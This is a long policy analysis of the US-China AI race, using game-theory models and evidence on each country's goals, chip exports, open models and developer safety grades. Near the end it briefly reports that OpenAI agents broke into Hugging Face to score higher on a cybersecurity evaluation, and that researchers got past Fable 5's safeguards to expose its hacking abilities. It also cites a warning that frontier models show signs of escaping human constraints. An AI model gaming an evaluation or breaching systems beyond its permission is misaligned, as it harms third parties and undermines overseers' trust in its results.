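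A firm in *Racing to Ruin* needs much less trust in its rival than a country in the RAND example, where a country with a stake of 40 has to be at least 80 percent sure that its rival is careful. The firm needs less trust because racing forever is almost certain death, and stopping can end the danger if its rival follows.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can discourage firms from stopping, though detecting it much sooner encourages them to. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes two years on average, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium. If it takes 15 months, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and neither goes first. Once detection takes less than about ten months, stopping first is worthwhile, and racing forever is no longer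 an equilibrium. A monitoring agreement that only somewhat improves detection could therefore do harm.

#### How careful the rival is

Each side may believe it is the safer one, which gives it an extra reason to deploy first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals the loss in a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two sides' perceived chances of building a safe system.

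This can make a diffusion country behave much like a frontier country. Suppose first and second place have the same values as before, each country would lose 400 points in a catastrophe, and each believes its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe.

| Country | Gain from deploying first if the rival seems equally safe | Gain if the rival seems only 80% safe |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier goal | 72 | 114 |
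| Diffusion goal | 18 | 62 |

A diffusion country that distrusts its rival's safety work gains 62 points by going first, nearly as much as a frontier country that trusts its rival does. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more the distrustful country gains by going first, so the people most worried about disaster may hurry the most. At least one country must be mistaken if each believes it is the safer one.

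Evidence that a rival's safety work is good could therefore reduce the pressure to race, even if it revealed nothing about the rival's goal. The same model implies that sharing evidence about capabilities slows a race while AGI is still far away, because a leader that knows its rival can't deploy soon has time for safety work. Sharing this evidence is riskier when AGI is close, because a follower that sees the leader about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

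### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is one of several works that question this description of the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would accelerate even if it knew that its rival would be careful. If the shared harm is great enough, no sensible government would do that.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements fit a coordination game, but a company that intended to race would also have a reason to make them.

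Calling an AI race a prisoner's dilemma can also do damage. A government that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma expects its rival to accelerate, and if the race is actually a coordination game, that expectation is enough to make the government accelerate too.

Those who model the race as a prisoner's dilemma can reply that a coordination game may end just as badly. Abraham and colleagues' model contains both games, and in both a country accelerates if it expects its rival to. Both countries race if even one has a stake above the threshold, or if they doubt each other enough.

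*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. Only the right-hand column of the payoff table then applies, and in that column the size of the shared cost makes no difference.

This reasoning, like that of the firms that build AGI at an expected loss, fails if the rival would see a slowdown and match it. So the disagreement is largely about the rival's goal and how quickly each side can observe the other.

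What governments should do depends on whether the race is a coordination game or a one-time prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, credible reassurance may be enough. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, reassurance fails because a country gains by accelerating even when it is certain its rival will be careful. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty, a shared prize or the prospect of retaliation.

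### Showing that a goal is diffusion

A government that only wants wide use of AI would like its rivals to believe that this is all it wants. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. The paper doesn't discuss diffusion goals, but many of the same difficulties apply to them.

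#### Why spending money doesn't prove it

Countries often try to show their intentions by giving something up. Patell and Guest argue that sacrifices made in advance work badly here, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from looking peaceful than a peaceful one does.

The result is the same in the extended RAND model. If an honest diffusion country with a stake of 10 convinces its rival to be careful, it avoids a race and the shared loss of 10 points. A secret racer with a stake of 70 accelerates anyway, but against a careful rival its chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 14 points. The racer therefore gains more from a good reputation than the honest country does.

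This is true for any stakes. A country races regardless only if (0.5 − *x*)·(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left side is also what it gains by deceiving its rival, while *c* is what the honest country gains by being believed. Even if a diffusion country spent heavily on AI for schools and clinics, a frontier country would find it worthwhile to spend as much to look like a diffusion country.

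#### Penalties for racing

A cost works better if only a country that races has to pay it. Patell and Guest discuss placing assets in escrow, which a country would forfeit if it broke its commitment and get back otherwise. The country with a stake of 70 gains a net 4 points by accelerating against a careful rival, so the certain loss of a 5-point deposit would stop it. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the deposit would have to be more than 8 points. Such a deposit makes the country act as if its stake were smaller, though it doesn't reveal what the country wants.

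Patell and Guest identify two problems that weaken commitments of this kind:

- **Power shift:** Winning may change what a penalty is worth. A deposit that looks large today could seem trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied, and damage to its reputation may not matter if no other country can punish it.
- **Type shift:** Goals can change. A new government may want something different, or the same government may become more ambitious when dominance comes within reach.

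Type shift is a particular problem when a country's goal is diffusion. A country that sincerely doesn't care about being first today may later see its rival close to AGI and decide that second place would be intolerable. Patell and Guest suggest ongoing diplomacy as a partial remedy, because repeated contact gives fresh evidence of what a government wants.

#### What a rival would have to verify

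A country could also try to make racing impossible, for example by giving up the ability to train frontier models. Rivals would then need to verify that its known AI systems are what it says they are, and that it has no secret ones. According to Patell and Guest, ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

Diffusion makes this harder in one respect, because running AI for a whole economy takes many chips, and a country could switch some of them to training. Inspectors would have to check how the chips were used as well as how many there were.

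Rivals may judge a government by a goal other than its own. Patell and Guest cite research finding that after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that sincerely wanted wide use of AI would have trouble convincing anyone of that while its leading lab announced that it was racing to AGI.

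Partial evidence can be enough to reassure a rival, however. Patell and Guest point out that an uncertain rival is easier to reassure, because the evidence only has to keep its estimate of the risk below the level at which it would act. In the extended RAND model, a rival with a stake of 20 holds back until it thinks a race is more than 60 percent likely, so fairly weak evidence may be enough. A rival with a stake of 48 has to be at least 96 percent sure that the other country is careful before it holds back. Two diffusion countries could therefore reassure each other with evidence that wouldn't satisfy a more ambitious rival.

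## What the United States and China count as winning

The American and Chinese governments both want to build the most capable AI and to put AI to use. Commentators often describe the United States as racing mainly to build it and China as racing mainly to use it. If they are right, the two countries resemble the frontier country and the diffusion country in the earlier examples. But the heads of some Chinese AI companies talk about AGI far more than their government does.

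### Four tests of a country's goal

No single kind of evidence reveals what a country counts as winning, but four kinds together can narrow it down:

- Official texts set the targets that officials have to meet. Their wording also shows whether success depends on the rival. A country can put AI in 70 percent of its devices whatever anyone else does, but it can dominate only if others fall behind.
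- Spending on AI and computing power shows how much a country will pay for its goals. It doesn't always show which goal the money serves, because the same chips can serve both.
- Rules show what a government rewards and forbids, and sometimes which of its goals it will sacrifice.
- Companies' own aims matter because labs usually decide how fast to develop a model and how long to test it.

The clearest evidence of what a country counts as winning comes from choices between goals it can't pursue together. Any government can promise to lead in everything, but when it decides whether its companies may sell advanced chips to a rival, it has to choose between spreading its technology and protecting its lead.

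### What the United States wants

The White House titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It opens with President Donald Trump's statement that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's first section sets the goals of having the world's most powerful AI and leading in applying it.

The Action Plan identifies slow adoption, more than a shortage of models, as the bottleneck, especially in large, established organizations. Health care is among the slowest sectors, partly because people distrust the technology and the regulations are complex. The plan's remedies include places where companies can quickly test AI tools with regulators' help, and national standards for AI in fields such as energy and agriculture. The main American strategy document therefore contains a diffusion goal as well as a frontier goal.

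That diffusion goal is partly competitive. The plan directs the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to compare how widely American and rival security services use AI. It also aims to sell allies the whole American "technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, and warns that they will otherwise turn to America's rivals. The government's *AI Action Plan* website says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

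If that is true, coming second in exports would be worth little, and the American export goal is more like the earlier case of a supplier locking in customers than like a wish for better hospitals.

Later White House executive orders keep both goals. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links AI leadership to "dominance across many domains". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits the administration with speeding up adoption in government and industry, and attributes the American lead partly to its refusal to overregulate.

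The wording of an order can suggest a different goal from its contents. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025) describes a race for dominance in AI, and the Federal Register text (2025) compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission is largely a program for using AI in science, by building a platform that uses government data to train scientific models and automate research. Better science could also produce better AI.

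The gap between name and contents was even wider in September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order kept the existing legal definition and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. Trump had earlier polled social media followers on the name. The order renamed every AI system already covered by the law, but the new name could be mistaken for a government goal of building superintelligence.

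The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same day by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, is better evidence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government didn't ask the companies to slow down, even after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, which suggests that it values speed highly.

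#### Money, chips and companies

*China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings commentary from early 2026, puts the AI spending announced for the year by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. By October, the capital spending plans that Fortune reported for the same four companies added up to about $740 billion. These are private investments, and investors need paying customers. The spending is a huge bet on capable models and on demand for them, but it isn't evidence that investors would pay so much just to be first.

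Chip exports are a better test because the two goals conflict. The Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement of export controls, including ways to check where advanced chips are, and for new controls on parts of chipmaking machines. The government was therefore willing to let American companies lose sales to hold its rival back, which corresponds to a positive rivalry coefficient in Catalini and colleagues' model. But protecting the lead doesn't always come first. The government later relaxed the controls enough to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

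The leading American labs have the clearest frontier goal, which is to reach AGI. They were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted it within a few years, according to a 2025 article for The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke. The companies also used the race with China to argue for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data, so their warnings about China are partly lobbying and are weak evidence of what China wants.

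American companies want users too. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in 2025 that the United States had to win both an innovation race and a diffusion race (Munga, 2026, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*).

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw a difference between the labs and the government. In 2025, the Trump administration seemed more skeptical of AGI than the Biden administration and more concerned with keeping American technology dominant around the world. There is therefore some disagreement within the United States about which prize matters most.

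### What China wants

China's main policy for spreading AI is the "AI Plus" initiative. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its guidelines for the initiative in August 2025. They cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. The Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) lists the main targets:

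| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI widely integrated into the six areas, with new smart devices and AI agents reaching a penetration rate above 70 percent |
| 2030 | Penetration rate above 90 percent |
| 2035 | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |

China could meet these targets even if the United States had better models and used them more widely, so the targets give China little reason to try to beat other countries. However, in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), China will "take the lead" in integrating AI with the six areas by 2027. This could mean getting ahead of other countries, or integrating AI with these six areas before other areas.

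A related policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), is more openly competitive. It sets out plans to select 1,000 model companies and build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post notes that the AI Plus guidelines stop short of pursuing AGI, but takes their emphasis on foundational capabilities as a sign of larger ambitions.

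China's 15th Five-Year Plan also emphasizes use. It makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry, according to Brookings. The plan gives the central government more control over where data centers go. Local governments had been rushing to build them without a realistic idea of demand or electricity supply (Osaji, 2026, *China Is Running a Different AI Race*). China is also building a national network that lets companies use spare capacity in existing data centers.

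Osaji presents these measures as ways to make AI cheap enough to spread. They do lower costs, but they could also help the government assemble computing power for a large training run if it wanted one. Spending is clearer evidence of China's goals. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes narrower Chinese investments in manufacturing and consumer products, based on the theory that models built for specific commercial needs will pay off sooner than frontier models.

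#### Open models as exports

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and they are cheap to use online. Osaji puts the price of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Munga reports that developers have built more than 150,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the most of any family on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Google's models come second, with 83,000.

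The Chinese government encourages open-source AI development. President Xi Jinping called for it at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Government policies have supported open collaboration since at least 2015.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin attributes Chinese companies' open models to commercial competition, not to a national strategy. Alibaba released Qwen to bring in cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. ByteDance keeps its popular Doubao chatbot closed, and Alibaba has debated whether giving models away costs it too much revenue. The number of Chinese models in use abroad is therefore weaker evidence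 of the government's goal than it seems.

#### Companies that want AGI, and a party journal that fears it

Brookings finds that Chinese companies talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history. The two exceptions it names are DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. They matter because their companies make some of China's most widely used models and may have much more at stake in frontier AI than the government does.

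In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

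The essay is evidence of how bad the party's theorists think a catastrophe would be, not of how much they want to win. In the models, a government that believed the warning would count a catastrophe as a larger loss, which often makes a country more careful. But it might also see AGI as a more valuable prize.

### Is China running a different race?

Brookings, Osaji, Munga and Graylin all answer yes, though they stress different things. Brookings sees Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Munga describes one race to build the most advanced model and another to decide whose models the world uses, and argues that the American government has neglected the second. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go furthest, arguing that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use fears of Chinese AGI to justify it.

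Their three main reasons are that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, that China's top leaders had not made it a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leaders' long-term aim was instead to move the economy away from low-cost exports, partly by using AI.

The opposing view is that China also seeks AGI, or would if it had enough chips. Researchers at CSET have studied Chinese programs aimed at AGI. Some of the first camp's evidence also supports this view. Brookings says Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class foundation models. Graylin estimated that the gap between the two countries' best models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three months. Graylin uses this to argue that denying China chips doesn't work, but a country only a few months behind is still in the frontier race.

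The two sides disagree more about why China acts as it does than about what it does. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence is mostly about what Chinese advisers believed in 2025. A government that thinks AGI is far off has little reason to race for it now, even if it badly wants to be first. If it came to believe AGI was near, its behavior could change quickly without any change in its goal. The Qiushi essay suggests that some beliefs have already shifted, but it doesn't commit the government to building anything.

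Wide use of AI could also help a country reach the frontier. CSIS points out that early productivity gains might help pay for better models and infrastructure later. For years, a country following this plan would look like one whose main goal was wide use.

Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only hares alone. In this comparison, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting practical AI to work. Graylin recommends that both countries focus on practical AI first and pursue superintelligence together later. The comparison fits the coordination games in which each side holds back only if it trusts the other. But in a stag hunt, neither hunter can catch the stag alone. If one country could build superintelligence by itself, its rival's gains from practical AI might not be worth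 much afterwards.

### Telling a preference from a constraint

A country may stay out of the frontier race because it doesn't want to win or because it can't afford to try. The rescaling rule implies that these two reasons can lead to the same behavior.

In the lottery model, the frontier country has a stake of 80 and makes an effort of 12.8, while its rival makes an effort of 3.2. The rival may be content, with a stake of only 20, or constrained, with a stake of 80 but export controls that make each unit of effort cost four times as much. An outside observer sees the same effort in both cases.

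When the controls end, the content country's effort stays at 3.2, because the controls never held it back. The constrained country raises its effort to 20 and the frontier country responds by doing the same, which brings their combined effort from 16 to 40.

However, we can't identify a country's goal just from seeing it speed up when chips get cheaper. If each unit of effort cost half as much, both the content country and the constrained one would raise their effort from 3.2 to 8.9. Turning down a chance to go faster is stronger evidence of a country's goal.

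#### The chips that China didn't buy

China seems to have turned down such a chance. After the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, the Chinese government limited imports of the chip to help its own chip industry, according to Brookings. Graylin adds that companies needed official approval to buy it. In spring 2026, remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that China had bought none.

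China's refusal of foreign chips is the best evidence that its position is partly a choice, because a government determined to reach AGI within two years would probably have let its labs buy every chip they could get. But a government that expected a longer race might also refuse foreign chips, to secure a supply its rival couldn't cut off. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence against a sprint to AGI than against a frontier goal.

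#### Before and after the export controls

Another method is to compare behavior before and after the constraint appeared. Jin and colleagues find that both countries had policies supporting open-source AI before the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips, so China's preference for openness predates the tighter controls.

Limits on China's access to advanced chips seem to have strengthened its open-source AI development. Jin and colleagues counted *forks*, which are copies of a software project that developers make so they can change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by an average of 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China, but by only 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that limited access to advanced chips. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers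 also shifted toward methods that use less computing power.

This timing is consistent with a response to the controls but doesn't prove one, since popular new models may have come out in the same weeks. Forks also reflect only what developers do, not what the government or the leading labs want.

Different parts of China's approach probably have different causes. Its focus on efficiency seems to come largely from a shortage of chips. Distillation of American models may also explain some of the efficiency, though Brookings considers it only a partial factor. The targets for domestic use seem to be a preference, since better factories and hospitals would be worth having however many chips China had. China's approach to the frontier could reflect either constraint or preference, as the evidence fits both.

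The United States might also look more focused on the frontier than it is, because it can pursue frontier research more easily than adoption. American companies have easier access to advanced chips and to investors willing to fund years of losses, while distrust and complicated regulations slow adoption.

If Chinese labs get plenty of chips, from home or abroad, the share they use for training could help show what China counts as winning. Whether they give away their best models could also help. If a company gives its models away while it is behind but stops once it catches up, it was probably using openness as a way to compete.

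### Who is ahead in using AI?

If China has been pursuing wide use while the United States pursued the frontier, China might be expected to lead in adoption. CSIS finds that surveys disagree about whether it does:

| Survey | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Overall AI use | 56% | 57% |
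| McKinsey, March 2025 | Regular use for work | 25% | 15% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use both at work and privately | 31% | 42% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

(McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America.)

The surveys measure different things. An organization counts as a user even if only a few of its employees have tried AI, so a country can lead in AI use among organizations but trail in use among people. Even in the SAS survey, the most favorable to China, American organizations are slightly ahead in fully implementing AI.

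Which country leads can also depend on whether one counts the share of people who use AI or the total number of users. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that China has about 150 million users and the United States has 58 million, although a smaller share of China's people use AI. A company that wants customers or data might care more about the total, while a government that wants a more productive economy might care more about the share.

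China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States, but only about 16 percent more per working-age person. Its factories had about 2.03 million robots in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States. Using the working-age populations implied by Microsoft's figures, that is about 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people in China and 1.8 in the United States. The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which makes AI easier to use across an economy.

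American use of AI also depends partly on Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service system, for example, relies heavily on Qwen. Such use counts as a success for China if winning means having one's own models used most widely, but for the United States if winning means getting the most benefit from AI at home.

These figures describe results, so they can't show what either government wants. A country may set adoption targets because it values wide use or because it has fallen behind. But the surveys do cast doubt on the idea that each country has already won the contest it cares about most. The latest survey is from November 2025, which is old for such a fast-moving technology.

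### A rough range for each stake

The ranges below are judgments based on this evidence, not measurements. They estimate the two governments' stakes on the same scale as the frontier country's stake of 80 and the diffusion country's stake of 20.

| Prize | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Having the most capable AI first | 60 to 90 | 20 to 70 |
| Wide use at home | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 |
| Wide use abroad | 30 to 60 | 20 to 50 |

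The United States probably has a large stake in the AI frontier. Official texts call for dominance, and the government has accepted lost sales to slow China. The stake is below the maximum, because the government later allowed some of those sales and also cares about AI adoption.

China's stake in the frontier could be as low as the diffusion country's, nearly as high as the frontier country's, or almost anywhere in between. Its official targets and its refusal of American chips are consistent with a low stake. But a high stake is also possible if the government wants to be first but lacks the chips or doesn't yet believe that AGI is close.

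Neither country has much at stake in beating the other at using AI at home, even though that use may be enormously valuable. The main exception is military use, where each side's gain can be the other's loss.

Use abroad is more competitive, and the American range is higher because official US texts treat exports as a contest over global standards. How much either country could lose depends on how easily customers can switch. Munga gives the example of Sunflower, a language model for Uganda built on Qwen. For newer work, its developer chose Google's Gemma, which needs less computing power and fits on phones. If switching is usually this easy, the export stakes are near the low end of each country's range. If countries build whole systems around one supplier's chips and standards, the high end is more plausible.

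We can't simply add the stakes together, because a better frontier model may also win users. We also can't infer from them how hard the labs will race.

China's stake in the frontier is the most important uncertainty in predicting the race. With the American stake at 75, the middle of its range, raising China's stake from 20 to 70 increases total effort in the lottery model from 15.8 to 36.2. With China's stake at 45, the middle of its range, raising the American stake from 60 to 90 increases total effort only from 25.7 to 30.

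## Whether safety effort in the two countries fits the models

If the United States has more at stake at the frontier and China leans toward wide use, each model implies something different about how careful developers in the two countries will be.

| Assumption | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Stakes differ, and everyone's risks add up | Developers in both countries take more care than they would if both countries had frontier goals |
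| The most reckless competitor sets the risk | A rival's diffusion goal changes nothing, and careful developers loosen their limits to match the most reckless one |
| Only the winner's safety counts, and both sides know the lead | The leader takes more care when its lead is longer |
| China's main goal is wide use | Chinese developers do more for product safety than for protection against catastrophe, and the gap is wider than in the United States |
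| The leader misjudges its rival's goal | The leader justifies its speed by pointing to a rival that isn't racing |

Outsiders can't observe safety effort directly, so they have to infer it from what companies publish, how their models do in tests, and what the companies give up.

### Grades for American and Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a broad comparison of the two countries' developers. Seven reviewers, one of them based in China, graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. America's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

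The next table averages the letter grades by country, with 4 points for an A, 2 for a C and 0 for an F. Google DeepMind counts as American.

| Area | Five American developers | Three Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0 |

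Chinese developers show the pattern of safety effort that a diffusion goal should produce. They do almost as well as American developers on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, user privacy and watermarks. They get no credit for risk assessment, which mostly involves testing models for dangerous abilities, or for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

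American developers also do worse on existential safety than on current harms, but by 0.8 points instead of 1.4. The two countries nearly tie on current harms only because Meta and xAI got a D- and an F. The other three American companies average 2.2.

Regulation could produce the same pattern as a diffusion goal. The Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to China's rules rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to keep prohibited content out of their answers, and it requires security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. A company that cared only about reaching AGI would have to do the same work to offer a chatbot in China.

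Disclosure affects the grades too. An F for risk assessment may mean that a company doesn't test its models for dangerous abilities or that it doesn't publish the results. Four of the five American companies answered the institute's survey, but only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, did.

### What government tests and rules add

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This suggests that the company was following Chinese content rules. Censoring a model does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so counting that work as safety effort would make Chinese developers look more careful than they are.

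Tests of dangerous abilities are also hard to interpret. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Moonshot's next major model was significantly worse at hacking than the leading models. That could reflect caution or a general lag in capability.

The Decoder suggests another explanation, based on the American accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained a model on Fable's answers would get few examples of hacking. If this happened, some of Anthropic's safety work carried over to a Chinese model. Anthropic, however, has warned that copied models lose the original's safeguards.

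The US government has also restricted American developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that exposed the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. The government also told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

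When Moonshot released K3 in July, Fortune wrote that the government might loosen these controls to keep American companies ahead, or might try harder to hold China back. Looser controls would fit the prediction that a leader takes less care as its lead shrinks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its six American signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties. The audits could still lower risk by increasing safety effort. But the Accord applies only to American companies, so a later rise in American grades might result from the Accord and not be evidence about American goals.

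### Moonshot removes hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot announced a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking material from the training data and from the environments in which the model practices tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, but it still outperformed its predecessor.

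The decision probably cost Moonshot little business, because the company kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) finds it unusual for a launch post to describe so frankly how a company reduced an ability.

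Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because this standard depends on what other developers have built, it would allow Moonshot to release a stronger hacking model once a rival had a comparable one. Players in Polborn's model likewise end up matching the most reckless among them.

The decision is some evidence against the prediction that developers focused on diffusion neglect protection against catastrophe, because much of the benefit goes to people hackers would otherwise attack, most of whom aren't Moonshot's customers. But a developer that gives its models away has a special reason to remove dangerous abilities before release, since users can quickly strip out ordinary safeguards, as Forkast points out. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, although someone with the right data could train it back in.

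Moonshot may also have had a legal reason to filter its data. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Publishing a model's weights worldwide might count as exporting it. Moonshot almost certainly began filtering before the proposal came out, but it may have known that such rules were coming.

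### Anthropic delays its next model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects.

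Amodei said the six-week pause in pretraining would give the company time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. His explanation, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year.

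The delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because its other research continues. Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company continues the practice throughout the takeoff period. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

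Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company was between training runs anyway. In China, a center at Fudan University interprets Anthropic's initiative as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position by building a safety narrative. If Chinese officials agree, American restraint may do little to convince them that the United States is willing to slow down.

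#### The nearest rival may be American

Amodei's description of the race also raises doubts about how much China's goal affects American labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with a known lead, the leader's safety is its lead over the follower divided by the follower's enmity. With several followers, each of these ratios limits the leader's safety, so its safety equals the lowest one.

Suppose the leading American lab is three months ahead of another American lab and nine months ahead of a Chinese one. The Chinese lab affects the leader's safety only if its enmity is more than three times the American rival's. Even if the Chinese lab had the frontier country's enmity of 0.8, the American rival's would have to be below 0.27. Otherwise, even a complete change in China's goal would not affect how careful the leading lab is.

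#### Slowdowns after incidents

Safety effort can also rise because something goes wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken into the platform while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

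Anthropic had also made temporary changes to its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Who mentions rivals?

American companies mention competitors more openly when they explain why they can't slow down further than when they explain a particular safety measure.

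| Decision | Reason given | Rivals mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| US suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | National security | None named, though the order used export controls |
| OpenAI's training pause, July 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | None in the remarks Axios quotes |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Possible attacks on infrastructure, defense industry and government systems | None named |
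| Moonshot's removal of hacking data, October 2026 | Not extending the frontier of hacking ability | None named, but the frontier depends on other developers |
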